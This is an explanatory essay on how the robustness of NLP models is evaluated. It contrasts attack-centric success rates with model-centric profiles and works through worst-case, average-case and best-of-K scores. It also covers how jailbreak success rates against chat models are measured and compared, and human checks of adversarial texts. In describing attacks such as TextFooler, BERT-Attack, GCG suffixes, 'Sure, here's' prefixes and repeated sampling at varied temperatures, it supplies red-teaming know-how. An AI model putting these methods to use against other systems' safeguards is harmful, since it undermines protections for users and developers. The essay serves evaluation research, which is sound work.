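# Attack-centric and model-centric evaluation of robustness in NLP, and what practitioners learn from each

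## What robustness evaluation is, and the argument for centring it on the model

Robustness evaluation in natural language processing (NLP) tests language models on inputs unlike those they usually handle well, such as texts with typos, unusual wording or odd grammar, or texts deliberately altered to cause an error. A model can do very well on an ordinary test set and still fail on such inputs. Researchers disagree about how to organise the tests. Some start from attacks, which are procedures that search for inputs a model gets wrong, and judge a test by how often the attack succeeds. Others start from a particular model and the inputs it is likely to receive, and ask which of its weaknesses would matter in use.

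Take the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy." A sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, should label it positive. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, alter this sentence in several ways. Typos turn part of it into "swet adn playful". A synonym swap puts "naughty" where "playful" stood. A distracting addition leaves the sentence alone and appends "True is not False." None of these changes should turn a positive review into a negative one, and a robust classifier would keep its answer each time. (Whether "naughty" really means the same as "playful" is the sort of question that causes trouble later.)

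### The terms and the basic score

Such a change is called a perturbation. If it makes the model err although the correct answer has not changed, the perturbed text is an adversarial example. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) defines this formally. A classifier gives a text x its true label, and a small change Δx turns x into x* = x + Δx. If the classifier's most probable label for x* differs from the one it gave x, x* is an adversarial example. The plus sign comes from research on images, where one can add small numbers to pixel values. In a text, Δx means swapped words or letters, and it is hard to define which changes count as small.

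That difficulty is why validity is defined separately. A counted success is valid if the perturbed text keeps its correct label and the meaning of the part that determines the label. If "sweet" is changed to "sour", the classifier may well switch to negative, but negative would then be the correct label.

Tests also differ in access level, meaning what the tester can see of the model. A tester may see nothing and apply fixed rules, see only the model's decisions, see its confidence scores as well, or have its gradients, which show how each part of the input pushes the output up or down. The common label "black-box" is ambiguous because it is used both for attacks that use only the model's decisions and for attacks that use confidence scores. Access is one part of a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can do. A full threat model also sets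 a budget of attempts, queries or hours of computation.

The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate (ASR). For a classifier the basic formula is

ASR = (items classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) / (items classified correctly before the attack).

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a language model from Google, to classify short film reviews, and then attacked it. BERT was the strongest model available for such tasks at the time, but the attack cut its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. On 1,000 reviews, that means 860 correct answers before the attack and 115 after it. The attack flipped 745 answers, so the ASR is 745/860, or 86.6%. Dividing by all 1,000 reviews would give 74.5%. The paper loosely describes its success rate as wrong predictions over adversarial examples, but the rates it reports agree with the formula. For instance,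 on longer reviews from the IMDB film site, the accuracy of an older type of network fell from 89.8% to 0.3%, and the reported success rate is 99.7%.

The formula leaves a good deal out. It does not record whether the 745 altered reviews still read as they did before, what the attack could see, or how hard it had to try. (In this case it saw confidence scores and made 166 queries per review on average, for reviews of about 20 words.)

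### How the success rate became the number to beat

Attacks on text grew out of image research. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too slight for people to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image. This was harder to do with text because words are discrete and can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. Around 2017 researchers began to work around this by inserting phrases and misspelling words, and then increasingly by substituting words.

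PWWS, an attack by Ren and colleagues, looks up each word's synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and picks the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then measures how much each original word matters by replacing it with an unknown token. It ranks the words by combining this measure with the drop in probability caused by the chosen synonym, and replaces them in that order until the label flips. On IMDB reviews, this reduced one classifier's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50%, while random synonyms reduced it only to 45.36%. Ren and colleagues state that the more an attack lowers accuracy, the more effective it is.

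TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn to see which ones the model relies on. For each of those words, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that push a computed sentence-similarity score below a threshold. Jin and colleagues compare TextFooler with earlier attacks on two measures, the success rate and the share of words changed, and it has the highest success rate on every dataset.

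A year later, TextFooler was the baseline for an attack that uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the context. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) called the success rate "the core metric" and reported the highest rate up to then. On IMDB reviews, the new attack cut BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% under TextFooler. By the formula, those are success rates of 87.5% and 85.0%. The new attack also changed fewer words and needed well under half the queries, which may be the more impressive result. But in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, TextFooler lowered accuracy more on one of the datasets when the attacks altered the second sentence.

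Comparisons like these were hard to trust when each attack had its own code and was tested on its own sample of texts. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a toolkit that splits any attack into four parts: a goal that defines success, constraints on what may change, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that chooses among them. The toolkit includes 16 published attacks rebuilt from these parts, each of which a user can run with one command. In the paper's example, a BERT classifier rates the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rates it negative with 100% confidence when "Perfect" is changed to "Spotless". The toolkit made comparisons fairer, but it also made it very easy to produce more attack success rates.

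These researchers reported similarity scores and the share of words changed, and asked people to rate samples. But to show that a method was a new contribution, they relied on its success rate or the model's accuracy after the attack. This is attack-centric evaluation, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithm-centric".

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already objected to this whole style of work in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found well over fifty papers on defending image classifiers that assumed the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only slightly. They called such contests "toy games" and could not find a compelling example of a real system whose attacker would need an undetectable change. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A spammer writes the whole message rather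 than altering a random email, and needs only to keep the advertisement intact.

They wanted a security paper to specify an attacker's goals, knowledge and realistic range of actions, and to cite at least one real system as motivation. Their example of good practice was a spam filter that other researchers had designed to withstand the deliberate misspellings spammers were using at the time. They objected to calling work on small perturbations security, but they did not want that work to stop. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, noted that it could still be useful basic research.

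### Four uses of adversarial text

Text research had the same confusion, and Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, traced it to a mixing of purposes. They separate four roles that adversarial texts can play:

- Security: showing what a hostile user could do to a deployed system, such as a hate-speech filter.
- Evaluation: measuring how a model copes with inputs unlike its training data, including the varied writing of ordinary users.
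- Explanation: revealing part of how a model reaches its decisions, for example which words it leans on.
- Data augmentation: supplying extra training examples that make the model better or more robust.

An adversarial text that suits one of these purposes may suit another poorly. Small, fluent changes matter for augmentation because the altered texts become training data and keep their original labels. When Morris and colleagues trained a small classifier on TextFooler's examples, its accuracy under that attack rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 77.30% to 61.85%.

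In security, by contrast, someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter sees only whether the message went through. They have no confidence scores, cannot easily send hundreds of trial versions, and do not care whether the change is visible as long as the abuse is still legible. Real attackers put a space in the middle of a swear word. PWWS, run on an offensive sentence about a toaster, changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic", which no one trying to get the message across would do. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, keeping the malicious meaning and using few queries above making small changes and keeping the grammar correct. They allow for exceptions such as fake news, which works better if it reads well.

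By the same reasoning, they argue that the standard assumption in text attacks, access to confidence scores and nothing else, doesn't suit either hostile outsiders or developers very well. A hostile outsider sees only the model's decisions, while a developer who wants to evaluate, explain or improve a model has full access to it, including its gradients. They soften this position somewhat in the 2023 paper because computing gradients for very large models is slow. They also say they do not mean to discredit earlier attacks, most of which they consider useful for every role except security.

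### Three premises for a model-centric test

In their 2023 paper on the evaluation role, Chen and colleagues argue that practitioners, the people who build or deploy a model, learn very little from a success rate. They rely on three premises.

**A single attack measures few abilities.** Researchers tend to pick an attack by intuition or because it is the latest, and each attack produces one kind of altered text. A classifier that handles changed word endings, such as "watched" for "watch", may still fail on typos, and a synonym attack would test neither. Chen and colleagues propose treating each kind of change as a separate robustness dimension and showing a model's scores side by side as a profile. They choose dimensions by asking whether real users or attackers plausibly produce such inputs, whether researchers have studied the change long enough to have representative methods, and whether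 the set covers different abilities. Separate scores would matter little if they rose and fell together across models, because any one attack could then stand in for the rest.

**Some rules that attack papers inherited from earlier attack papers make little sense for someone testing their own model.** One restricts access to the model. Another requires changes to be hard to notice. A review with "chancs" for "chances" and "takke" for "take" is visibly altered, and a filter for unnatural text may reject it, but people often type like that. The usual scoring rule is also severe, since a model fails an item if it gets any altered version wrong. Chen and colleagues keep that worst-case score and add an average over all the versions.

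**Many counted successes are invalid.** Designing an attack for a high success rate favours changes that alter the meaning, because those flip labels most easily. Chen and colleagues give the example of a positive review that begins "I love the way that it took chances". BERT-Attack changes the opening to "I hate the way", the classifier switches to negative, and the attack is counted as a success. Li and colleagues, who designed BERT-Attack, knew of this risk and used a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks, because BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms when it proposes words. Such filters are the standard remedy, usually as a similarity threshold, but Chen and colleagues think one threshold cannot suit every kind of change. They prefer to give more weight to results at a low perturbation degree, where the attack has altered only a small part of the text, reasoning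 that lightly altered texts more often keep their meaning.

The premises describe separate problems, and fixing one would not fix the others. For example, an attack whose successes were all valid would still test only one kind of change, and a profile of many dimensions could still contain many invalid examples. If the premises all hold, a practitioner who reads "ASR 87%" cannot tell which ability failed, whether real inputs would ever trigger the failure, or how many of the counted failures were actually errors by the model.

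Chen and colleagues therefore want attacks to reveal "practical, important, and diversified vulnerabilities in models" rather than mainly to achieve higher success rates. They ask future researchers only for "a mild shift", and their own toolkit, RobTest, uses attack methods from the contest they criticise. A determined attacker could also use texts that fit none of the framework's dimensions, such as those that people write by hand to trick a model and those from attacks that mix several kinds of change. The framework leaves these out for now, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

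### The case for the strongest attack

People who work on security reply that a claim of safety is only as good as the strongest attack the system has survived. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as 1 − sup Risk(a, f), where f is the model, a is an attack, Risk is the expected damage, and "sup" picks out the highest value over all the attacks that the threat model admits. Testers can't try every attack, so the ones they run show only that the worst case is at least that bad, and if those attacks are weak, the true figure may be far higher. On this view, an attack with a higher success rate gives a better measurement, provided the successes are real. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, say that researchers on image models settled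 on full access to the model for this reason, because it permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate estimate. History supports them, since most of the improvised defences of the past decade failed later tests, often against attacks that already existed when the defences came out. Gilmer and colleagues, despite their doubts about the contest, count 18 defences that three follow-up papers showed to be weaker than reported. Testing only against the clumsy tricks of ordinary spammers would not have revealed these weaknesses.

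### The same dispute over chat models

Chat models have largely replaced the classifiers in these experiments, and the dispute has resumed. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Some jailbreaks simply add an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", and others hide the request in a code. The success rate is now the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, and the judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. Since there is no original label to flip, validity now depends on whether the answer actually contains what the attacker wanted.

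Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two of these rates can be compared. Suppose a new jailbreak method succeeds on 65% of attempts against some model and an older method on 40%. These figures describe those particular runs, but they show that the new method is better only if both estimate the same kind of quantity, with comparable goals and conditions, and the judge applies the intended standard of success. The paper likens many published comparisons to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Precise measurement doesn't solve the problem, since one could define a harmful answer as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly without measuring harm.

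Chen and colleagues made a similar complaint about classifiers, and there is some sign that the problem matters in practice. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that, in a test of five families of attack on seven chat models, the ranking of the models depended on how the testers measured success.

The argument for strong attacks has also come back, and Schwinn and colleagues argue both sides. They fault their field for chasing record attack scores against commercial models that only the companies can inspect, and would prefer smaller problems with reproducible results. But they also consider the automated attacks of early 2025 too weak. People writing jailbreaks by hand still did better than the algorithms, which suggests that the automated tests were making models look more robust than they were.

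## What each kind of score measures: a mathematical comparison

Suppose a tester makes many altered versions of each sentence in a test set and runs them all through a classifier. The result is a grid of right and wrong answers. A success rate and an average each reduce the grid to a single number, but they can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Worst case and average case

Let the test set have n sentences, and let pᵢ be the share of sentence i's variants that the model gets wrong. Then

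average-case score = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

worst-case score = (number of sentences with pᵢ = 0) / n.

If a model gets one of a sentence's thousand variants wrong, it loses all credit for that sentence in the worst-case score but only a thousandth of the credit in the average score.

Attack papers have been reporting the worst-case score in another form. If the unaltered sentence counts as one of the variants, the worst-case score equals the accuracy before the attack times (1 − ASR), which is the accuracy after the attack, such as BERT's 11.5% under TextFooler. Strictly speaking, this figure is an upper limit on the true worst-case score, because no attack tries every variant. Chen and colleagues added the average partly because heavy changes push the worst-case score so close to zero under most attacks that it can't distinguish a better model from a worse one.

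Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the worst case a general form:

worst-case loss = average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ].

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, f is the model, D measures how far the altered input x′ is from x, ε is the largest distance allowed, and L is the loss, a penalty for a wrong answer. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this expression equals one minus the worst-case score. Replacing the maximum with a mean gives one minus the average-case score.

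A maximum is harder to estimate than a mean. A few hundred random variants are often enough to estimate a mean, but they may easily miss the maximum, since the one variant that breaks the model may not be among them. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A search for failures might find it. If a powerful adversary searches hard and finds nothing, that is strong evidence that bad luck won't cause a failure either, which is a reason to test with strong attacks even where nobody expects an attacker.

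### One curve joins the two scores

Someone who picks a variant of sentence i at random causes an error with probability pᵢ. If they pick K variants independently, the model escapes only by getting all K right, which has probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ, and for the whole test set it is

F(K) = average over all i of [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ ].

With a single attempt, F(1) is the average of the failure rates, which is one minus the average-case score. As K grows, the probability of failure approaches one for every sentence that has a failing variant and stays at zero for the rest. F(K) therefore approaches one minus the worst-case score, so the two scores correspond to the two ends of the same curve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression for chat models, where pᵢ is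 the chance that one attempt gets a harmful request answered.

Three invented models show how much the curve can matter. Model A is wrong on 2% of the variants of every sentence, and model B is wrong on 60%. Model C is wrong on all variants of 5% of the sentences and right on all variants of the rest. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Average-case score | Worst-case score | Fails within 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
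|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 87 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 60 | 84 | 94 | over 99 | over 99 |
| C | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The worst-case score gives A and B the same zero, although B is wrong thirty times as often. The average puts A ahead of C. But A's chance of failure passes C's 5% at the third try, and from then on C is the safer model. (The tries are random draws that may repeat. If every sentence had exactly 100 variants and someone worked through them without repeats, A would fail by the 99th at the latest.)

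The average measures how often a model misreads a message that an ordinary user types once, with whatever typos it happens to contain. Out of 10,000 such messages, A misreads 200, C 500 and B 6,000. The average doesn't show how these errors are distributed across sentences. If A misreads a message, typing it again will nearly always help. C misreads the same 5% of sentences every time, and if those sentences were all in one dialect, speakers of that dialect would get wrong answers however carefully they typed.

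The middle of the curve applies to an outsider who sees only whether a message got through and has a limited number of attempts, such as a spammer who must succeed before the provider closes the account. A is the better filter if the provider closes the account after two attempts, but C is better if it allows ten. The far end applies to someone who has unlimited attempts, or who can see enough of the model to work out which variant will fail. Random draws overstate A's robustness against an attacker who can see into the model, because that attacker might use gradients to find one of the failing 2% on the first or second try.

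C's advantage also depends on the attacker having to use a given sentence. The spammer in the objection by Gilmer and colleagues writes the whole message and can switch to a different one. If each attempt uses a new random sentence, only the average failure rate matters. C then fails within ten attempts 40% of the time, against 18% for A, and within 100 attempts more than 99% of the time, against 87%. Once the spammer has found one of C's weak sentences, they can keep using it. A worst-case score of 95 is therefore evidence of protection only against attackers who need to get one particular message through.

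A score can also use a threshold between the two ends. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, train image classifiers to withstand most changes rather than all of them, because training against the worst case can make a model overly conservative and less accurate on ordinary inputs. A score based on their idea might give a model credit for a sentence if the model gets at least 95% of the variants right. A would then score 100, C 95 and B 0. That seems a fair summary for someone worried about typos, but it would badly mislead someone worried about a patient attacker.

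### When some items are much weaker than others

A and B are unrealistic because their failure rates are the same for every sentence. Chen and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on at least 100 misspelled variants of each of 1,000 short film reviews. With about 5% of the characters altered at random, the average-case score was 90.1 and the worst-case score was 35.5. If the model had failed on 9.9% of the variants of every review, its chance of getting 100 variants of a review right would have been 0.901¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. It got every variant right for more than a third of the reviews, so its failures must have been concentrated in the others.

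In the same test, restricting the typos to words that the model's confidence scores showed to be important lowered the average score to 71.7 but raised the worst-case score to 66.3. The targeted typos caused errors more often, but in fewer reviews. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because altering only certain words leaves fewer possible variants to search. A measured worst-case score therefore covers only the variants tried, and a narrow attack can make a model look more robust than an untargeted one does.

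Two models with the same average-case score can be very different to attack when failure rates are uneven across sentences. Model D, for example, has the same average-case score as A, but its failure rates follow a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters a = 0.4 and b = 19.6. The mean is a/(a + b), or 2%, but most sentences are below that and a few are far above it. D fails within 10 tries 15% of the time, within 100 tries 52% and within 1,000 tries 80%. The figures for A are 18%, 87% and practically 100%.

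Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a simple rule from this model. For large K, the share of requests that have not yet given way is roughly

1 − F(K) ≈ c × K⁻ᵃ,

where c is a constant that depends on a and b. The parameter a reflects how many requests have failure rates close to zero, and a smaller a means that success grows more slowly. At a = 0.4, each doubling of the attempts breaks about a quarter of the requests that are still holding out. The rule lets a tester extrapolate from a small test. If an attack has broken 60% of requests within 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × (100/1,000)^0.4, or 84%. When Feng and colleagues predicted success at 1,000 attempts from 100, this method was off by less than 2 points on average, compared with 12 for a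 simpler baseline. They also saw two curves cross in a real test, where simple random alterations of the text succeeded less often than a rival jailbreak on one attempt but more often by the fifteenth.

Schaeffer and colleagues reached a similar rule while explaining a puzzle. The chance that a model resists all K attempts at a single request falls exponentially with K, but the average over many requests often falls much more slowly, as a power of K. They proved that this happens when enough requests have tiny success rates, because those requests dominate the average once the easy ones have succeeded. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, was an exception that fits this explanation. In the jailbreak data they used, every request to it succeeded within the allowed attempts, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

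Extrapolation can be wrong for very large numbers of attempts. A Beta distribution has no requests with a failure rate of exactly zero, so it predicts that every request will eventually fail, which would be wrong for a model like C. Testing can't easily show whether a request's failure rate is really zero. A request that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 random attempts without a failure, and much rarer failures will nearly always go unseen.

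*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out other limits. Repeating an attack that succeeds 1% of the time gives it about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, without any improvement in the attack. This holds only if the attempts are independent and the success rate stays fixed. Many jailbreaks adjust each new prompt to the model's last reply, so the calculation may not apply to them. The number of replies is also an incomplete measure of effort, because one method may use hours of computation to produce a prompt that another takes from a template.

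The comparison so far assumes that one success is enough. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all K attempts succeed, so it averages pᵢᴷ over the requests. Random variants succeed against B 60% of the time, so ten attempts almost always include at least one success, but all ten succeed only 0.6% of the time. Against C, both figures are 5%. Both are called attack success rate, but someone who needs a single harmful answer will care about the "at least once" figure, while someone who wants to build a service on the jailbreak will care about the "all ten" figure.

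### Weighting the score by how much of the text has changed

The scores so far treat all variants alike, but Chen and colleagues give lightly altered texts more weight. They measure the perturbation degree in several ways: as the share of characters edited for an attacker's typos, as the share of words changed for ordinary users' typos and for word swaps, and as one minus a computed similarity for whole sentences. At each degree they find a robustness score θ, which may be either a worst-case or an average-case score. They then combine these scores, going from the highest degree to the lowest:

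V₁ = θ₁

Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ, for t = 2, …, n.

The final score is Vₙ. The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the running value survives each step.

Take a model that scores 0.1 on the most heavily altered texts and then 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 as the changes get lighter. With β = 0.5, the value of V goes from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.35, 0.575 and finally 0.7375, or about 0.74. With β = 0.2 the final score is 0.87, and with β = 0.8 it is 0.44. Writing out the sum shows why:

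| β | Weight on θ₁ (heaviest changes) | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ | θ₅ (lightest changes) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.160 | 0.800 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.410 | 0.102 | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.44 |

The lightest changes always have the weight 1 − β, so a smaller β puts more emphasis on them. The paper mistakenly states that a "smaller β will more emphasize the importance of evaluation on high-perturbed samples" and recommends a smaller β for high-stakes uses. The error is in both the preprint by Chen and colleagues and the published version. A developer who follows this advice for a high-stakes system will choose a small β and get the higher score of 0.87 instead of the stricter test they wanted.

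Chen and colleagues use β = 0.5 throughout, so the mix-up doesn't affect their results. A smaller discrepancy is that the final scores they print match the formula only if the running value starts at zero instead of θ₁. For the random typos, their final average-case score is 82.7, while the formula as written gives 83.1. This hardly matters at β = 0.5, but with a start at zero, seven degrees and β = 0.8, even a perfect model would score only 79 out of 100.

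A more basic weakness is that the formula uses the same weights for every kind of change. A text may remain valid after heavy changes to its word endings but become invalid after light synonym substitution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is approximate and suggest basing the weights on how many texts human annotators judge valid at each degree, which would tie the score directly to validity. Because the current final score combines a measurement of the model with a guess about which test texts can be trusted, a report should also give the separate θ values.

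### When two success rates can be compared

Much of the difficulty in comparing success rates comes from unreported differences in K. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a reported rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester must state what counts as success, which population of requests the test set represents, what attackers know and what resources they may use, and how results from many attempts are combined into one verdict per request. The term "attack success rate" is misleading because it usually refers to the share of the attacker's goals that were met, and one goal may take hundreds of attacks.

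A comparison of reported rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying probabilities would support the claim. The second is that each reported rate is a valid measurement of its own probability.

Their main example of failed coherence is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an established one, on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. The established method, GCG, computes a string of characters to add to the request. It ran for 500 steps, after which the model gave a single reply. The new method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It used 49 settings with eight replies each, and counted the best of the 392. A request that succeeds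 on only 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The figures therefore compare the new method's success over 392 attempts with GCG's success on one, and can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the strings that GCG produced during its run.

They then repeated the experiment with 49 replies at each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 climbed as the settings became more random. This happened because failure rates varied widely between requests. More randomness made success less likely for many requests, but it raised others from practically zero to a small chance per reply, which made at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely. The vulnerability that Huang and colleagues attributed to certain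 settings therefore came mostly from combining random settings with repeated attempts.

A large comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Junjie Chu and colleagues had a similar problem. Each jailbreak had about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline, the plain request without a jailbreak, had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but there is little evidence that a jailbreak helps unless it clearly outperforms repeating the plain request.

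Scores with the same label can measure different things. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests that at least one prompt template breaks, and others use it for the success rate of the single best template. If each of two templates broke a different half of the requests, the Top-1 score would be 100% under the first definition and 50% under the second.

Comparisons between topics are also risky. If a model answers more of the harmful requests about adult content than about crime, the adult-content requests may have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate's test in the other. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from what real users ask a deployed system. It would then show practitioners how often the system misbehaves on each topic in use.

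Measurement can fail even when the underlying probabilities are comparable. Say that a judge recognises a share h of the real successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures. If the true success rate is q, the expected result is

measured rate = h × q + f × (1 − q).

Chouldechova and colleagues give a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge has h = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on one system and h = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the other. Two systems' measured rates may therefore not be comparable even when the same judge scores both with the same overall accuracy.

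Nguyen and colleagues warn that false alarms also accumulate with the number of attempts. Real judges make errors large enough for this to matter. If a model never gives a harmful answer but a judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies at random, 87% of the requests will appear to have succeeded within 100 attempts, exactly matching model A's curve.

A success rate can mislead when the requests don't clearly break the rules they are meant to break. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage rules, and the models they tested answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven.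 Yet a success rate above 80% on this topic had been used as evidence that OpenAI's models were breaking the company's rules.

These conditions apply only to claims about how often something happens. If an attack produces a dangerous answer even once, it proves that the model can give that answer, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept such findings as valuable without a rate.

### The question behind each score

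The choice of score matters however large the test set is. For tasks with a fixed set of possible outputs, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* shows that as the test set grows, the success rate converges to the model's vulnerability to the family of attacks in the test. Adding items makes the success rate less noisy but doesn't add new attacks to that family.

| Score | Question it answers | Question it cannot answer |
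|---|---|---|
| Average-case score | How often will the model be right on a message with a random variation of this kind? | Could someone who keeps trying make it fail? |
| Worst-case score | For how many items did every variant tried leave the model right? | Are failing variants common or rare, and would untried ones fail? |
| Failure within K attempts | What are the chances of an attacker with this budget? | What could an attacker do who learns from each attempt? |
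| Degree-weighted score | How well does the model hold up if light changes count most? | Were the altered texts valid, and do real users make such changes? |

Testers cannot tell from any of these scores which changes occur in practice, so they need another source for that information. The average-case score is only as realistic as the variants used to compute it.

A single attack success rate can also leave a developer unsure what to repair. Model A fails on 87% of sentences within 100 attempts. A second model that fails on every variant of 87% of sentences, and on no variant of the rest, would have the same rate. Limiting each user to three attempts would cut Model A's failures to 6% but would not reduce the second model's, which would need retraining. Reporting the success rate after one attempt alongside the rate after 100 would distinguish the two models.

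## Checks of what counts as a successful attack

All of these scores count a success as valid if the altered text passes the attack's own filters, even if no person has read it. From 2020 onwards, several teams had people read samples that published attacks had counted as successes. These studies used BERT-generation classifiers, so their numbers are dated, but the same problem has come back with chat models.

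### People read the altered texts

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) separates four constraints that an altered text may have to meet, and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammar. Heavy misspelling, such as "5umm3r's", breaks the overlap constraint, which limits how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the non-suspicion constraint, because a reader may suspect that someone has tampered with the line.

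The constraints that matter depend on the attack's purpose. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, while people who download a pirated PDF may know that the uploader has altered it and not care. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the correct label too, but if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the label.

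Morris and colleagues then checked whether TextFooler and an older genetic attack preserved meaning, as both were supposed to. The genetic attack works over many rounds, producing new altered texts from the most promising earlier ones. For each combination of attack and dataset, the team drew 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each from paid online workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The team set the threshold at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

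Some attacks change the meaning of the text. In one review "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and in another a "powerful" story became a "pompous" one. The classifier's prediction changed both times, which is hard to call an error when the meaning had changed too. A grammar checker found more mistakes in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's. Workers asked whether short film reviews were real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

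The team then tightened TextFooler's filters to match what people accept. They asked workers about word pairs and passages at various levels of computed similarity, and set each filter at a level where people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. For swapped words, this raised the minimum similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. They also added the grammar checker but did not change the search method. The table shows the results against BERT. The task in the last two datasets is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and workers did not rate those datasets.

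| Dataset | Success rate, original filters (%) | Success rate, stricter filters (%) | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | – | – |

The word filter caused most of the drop in the attack success rate. Removing it raised the rate back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker changed the rate by less than two points.

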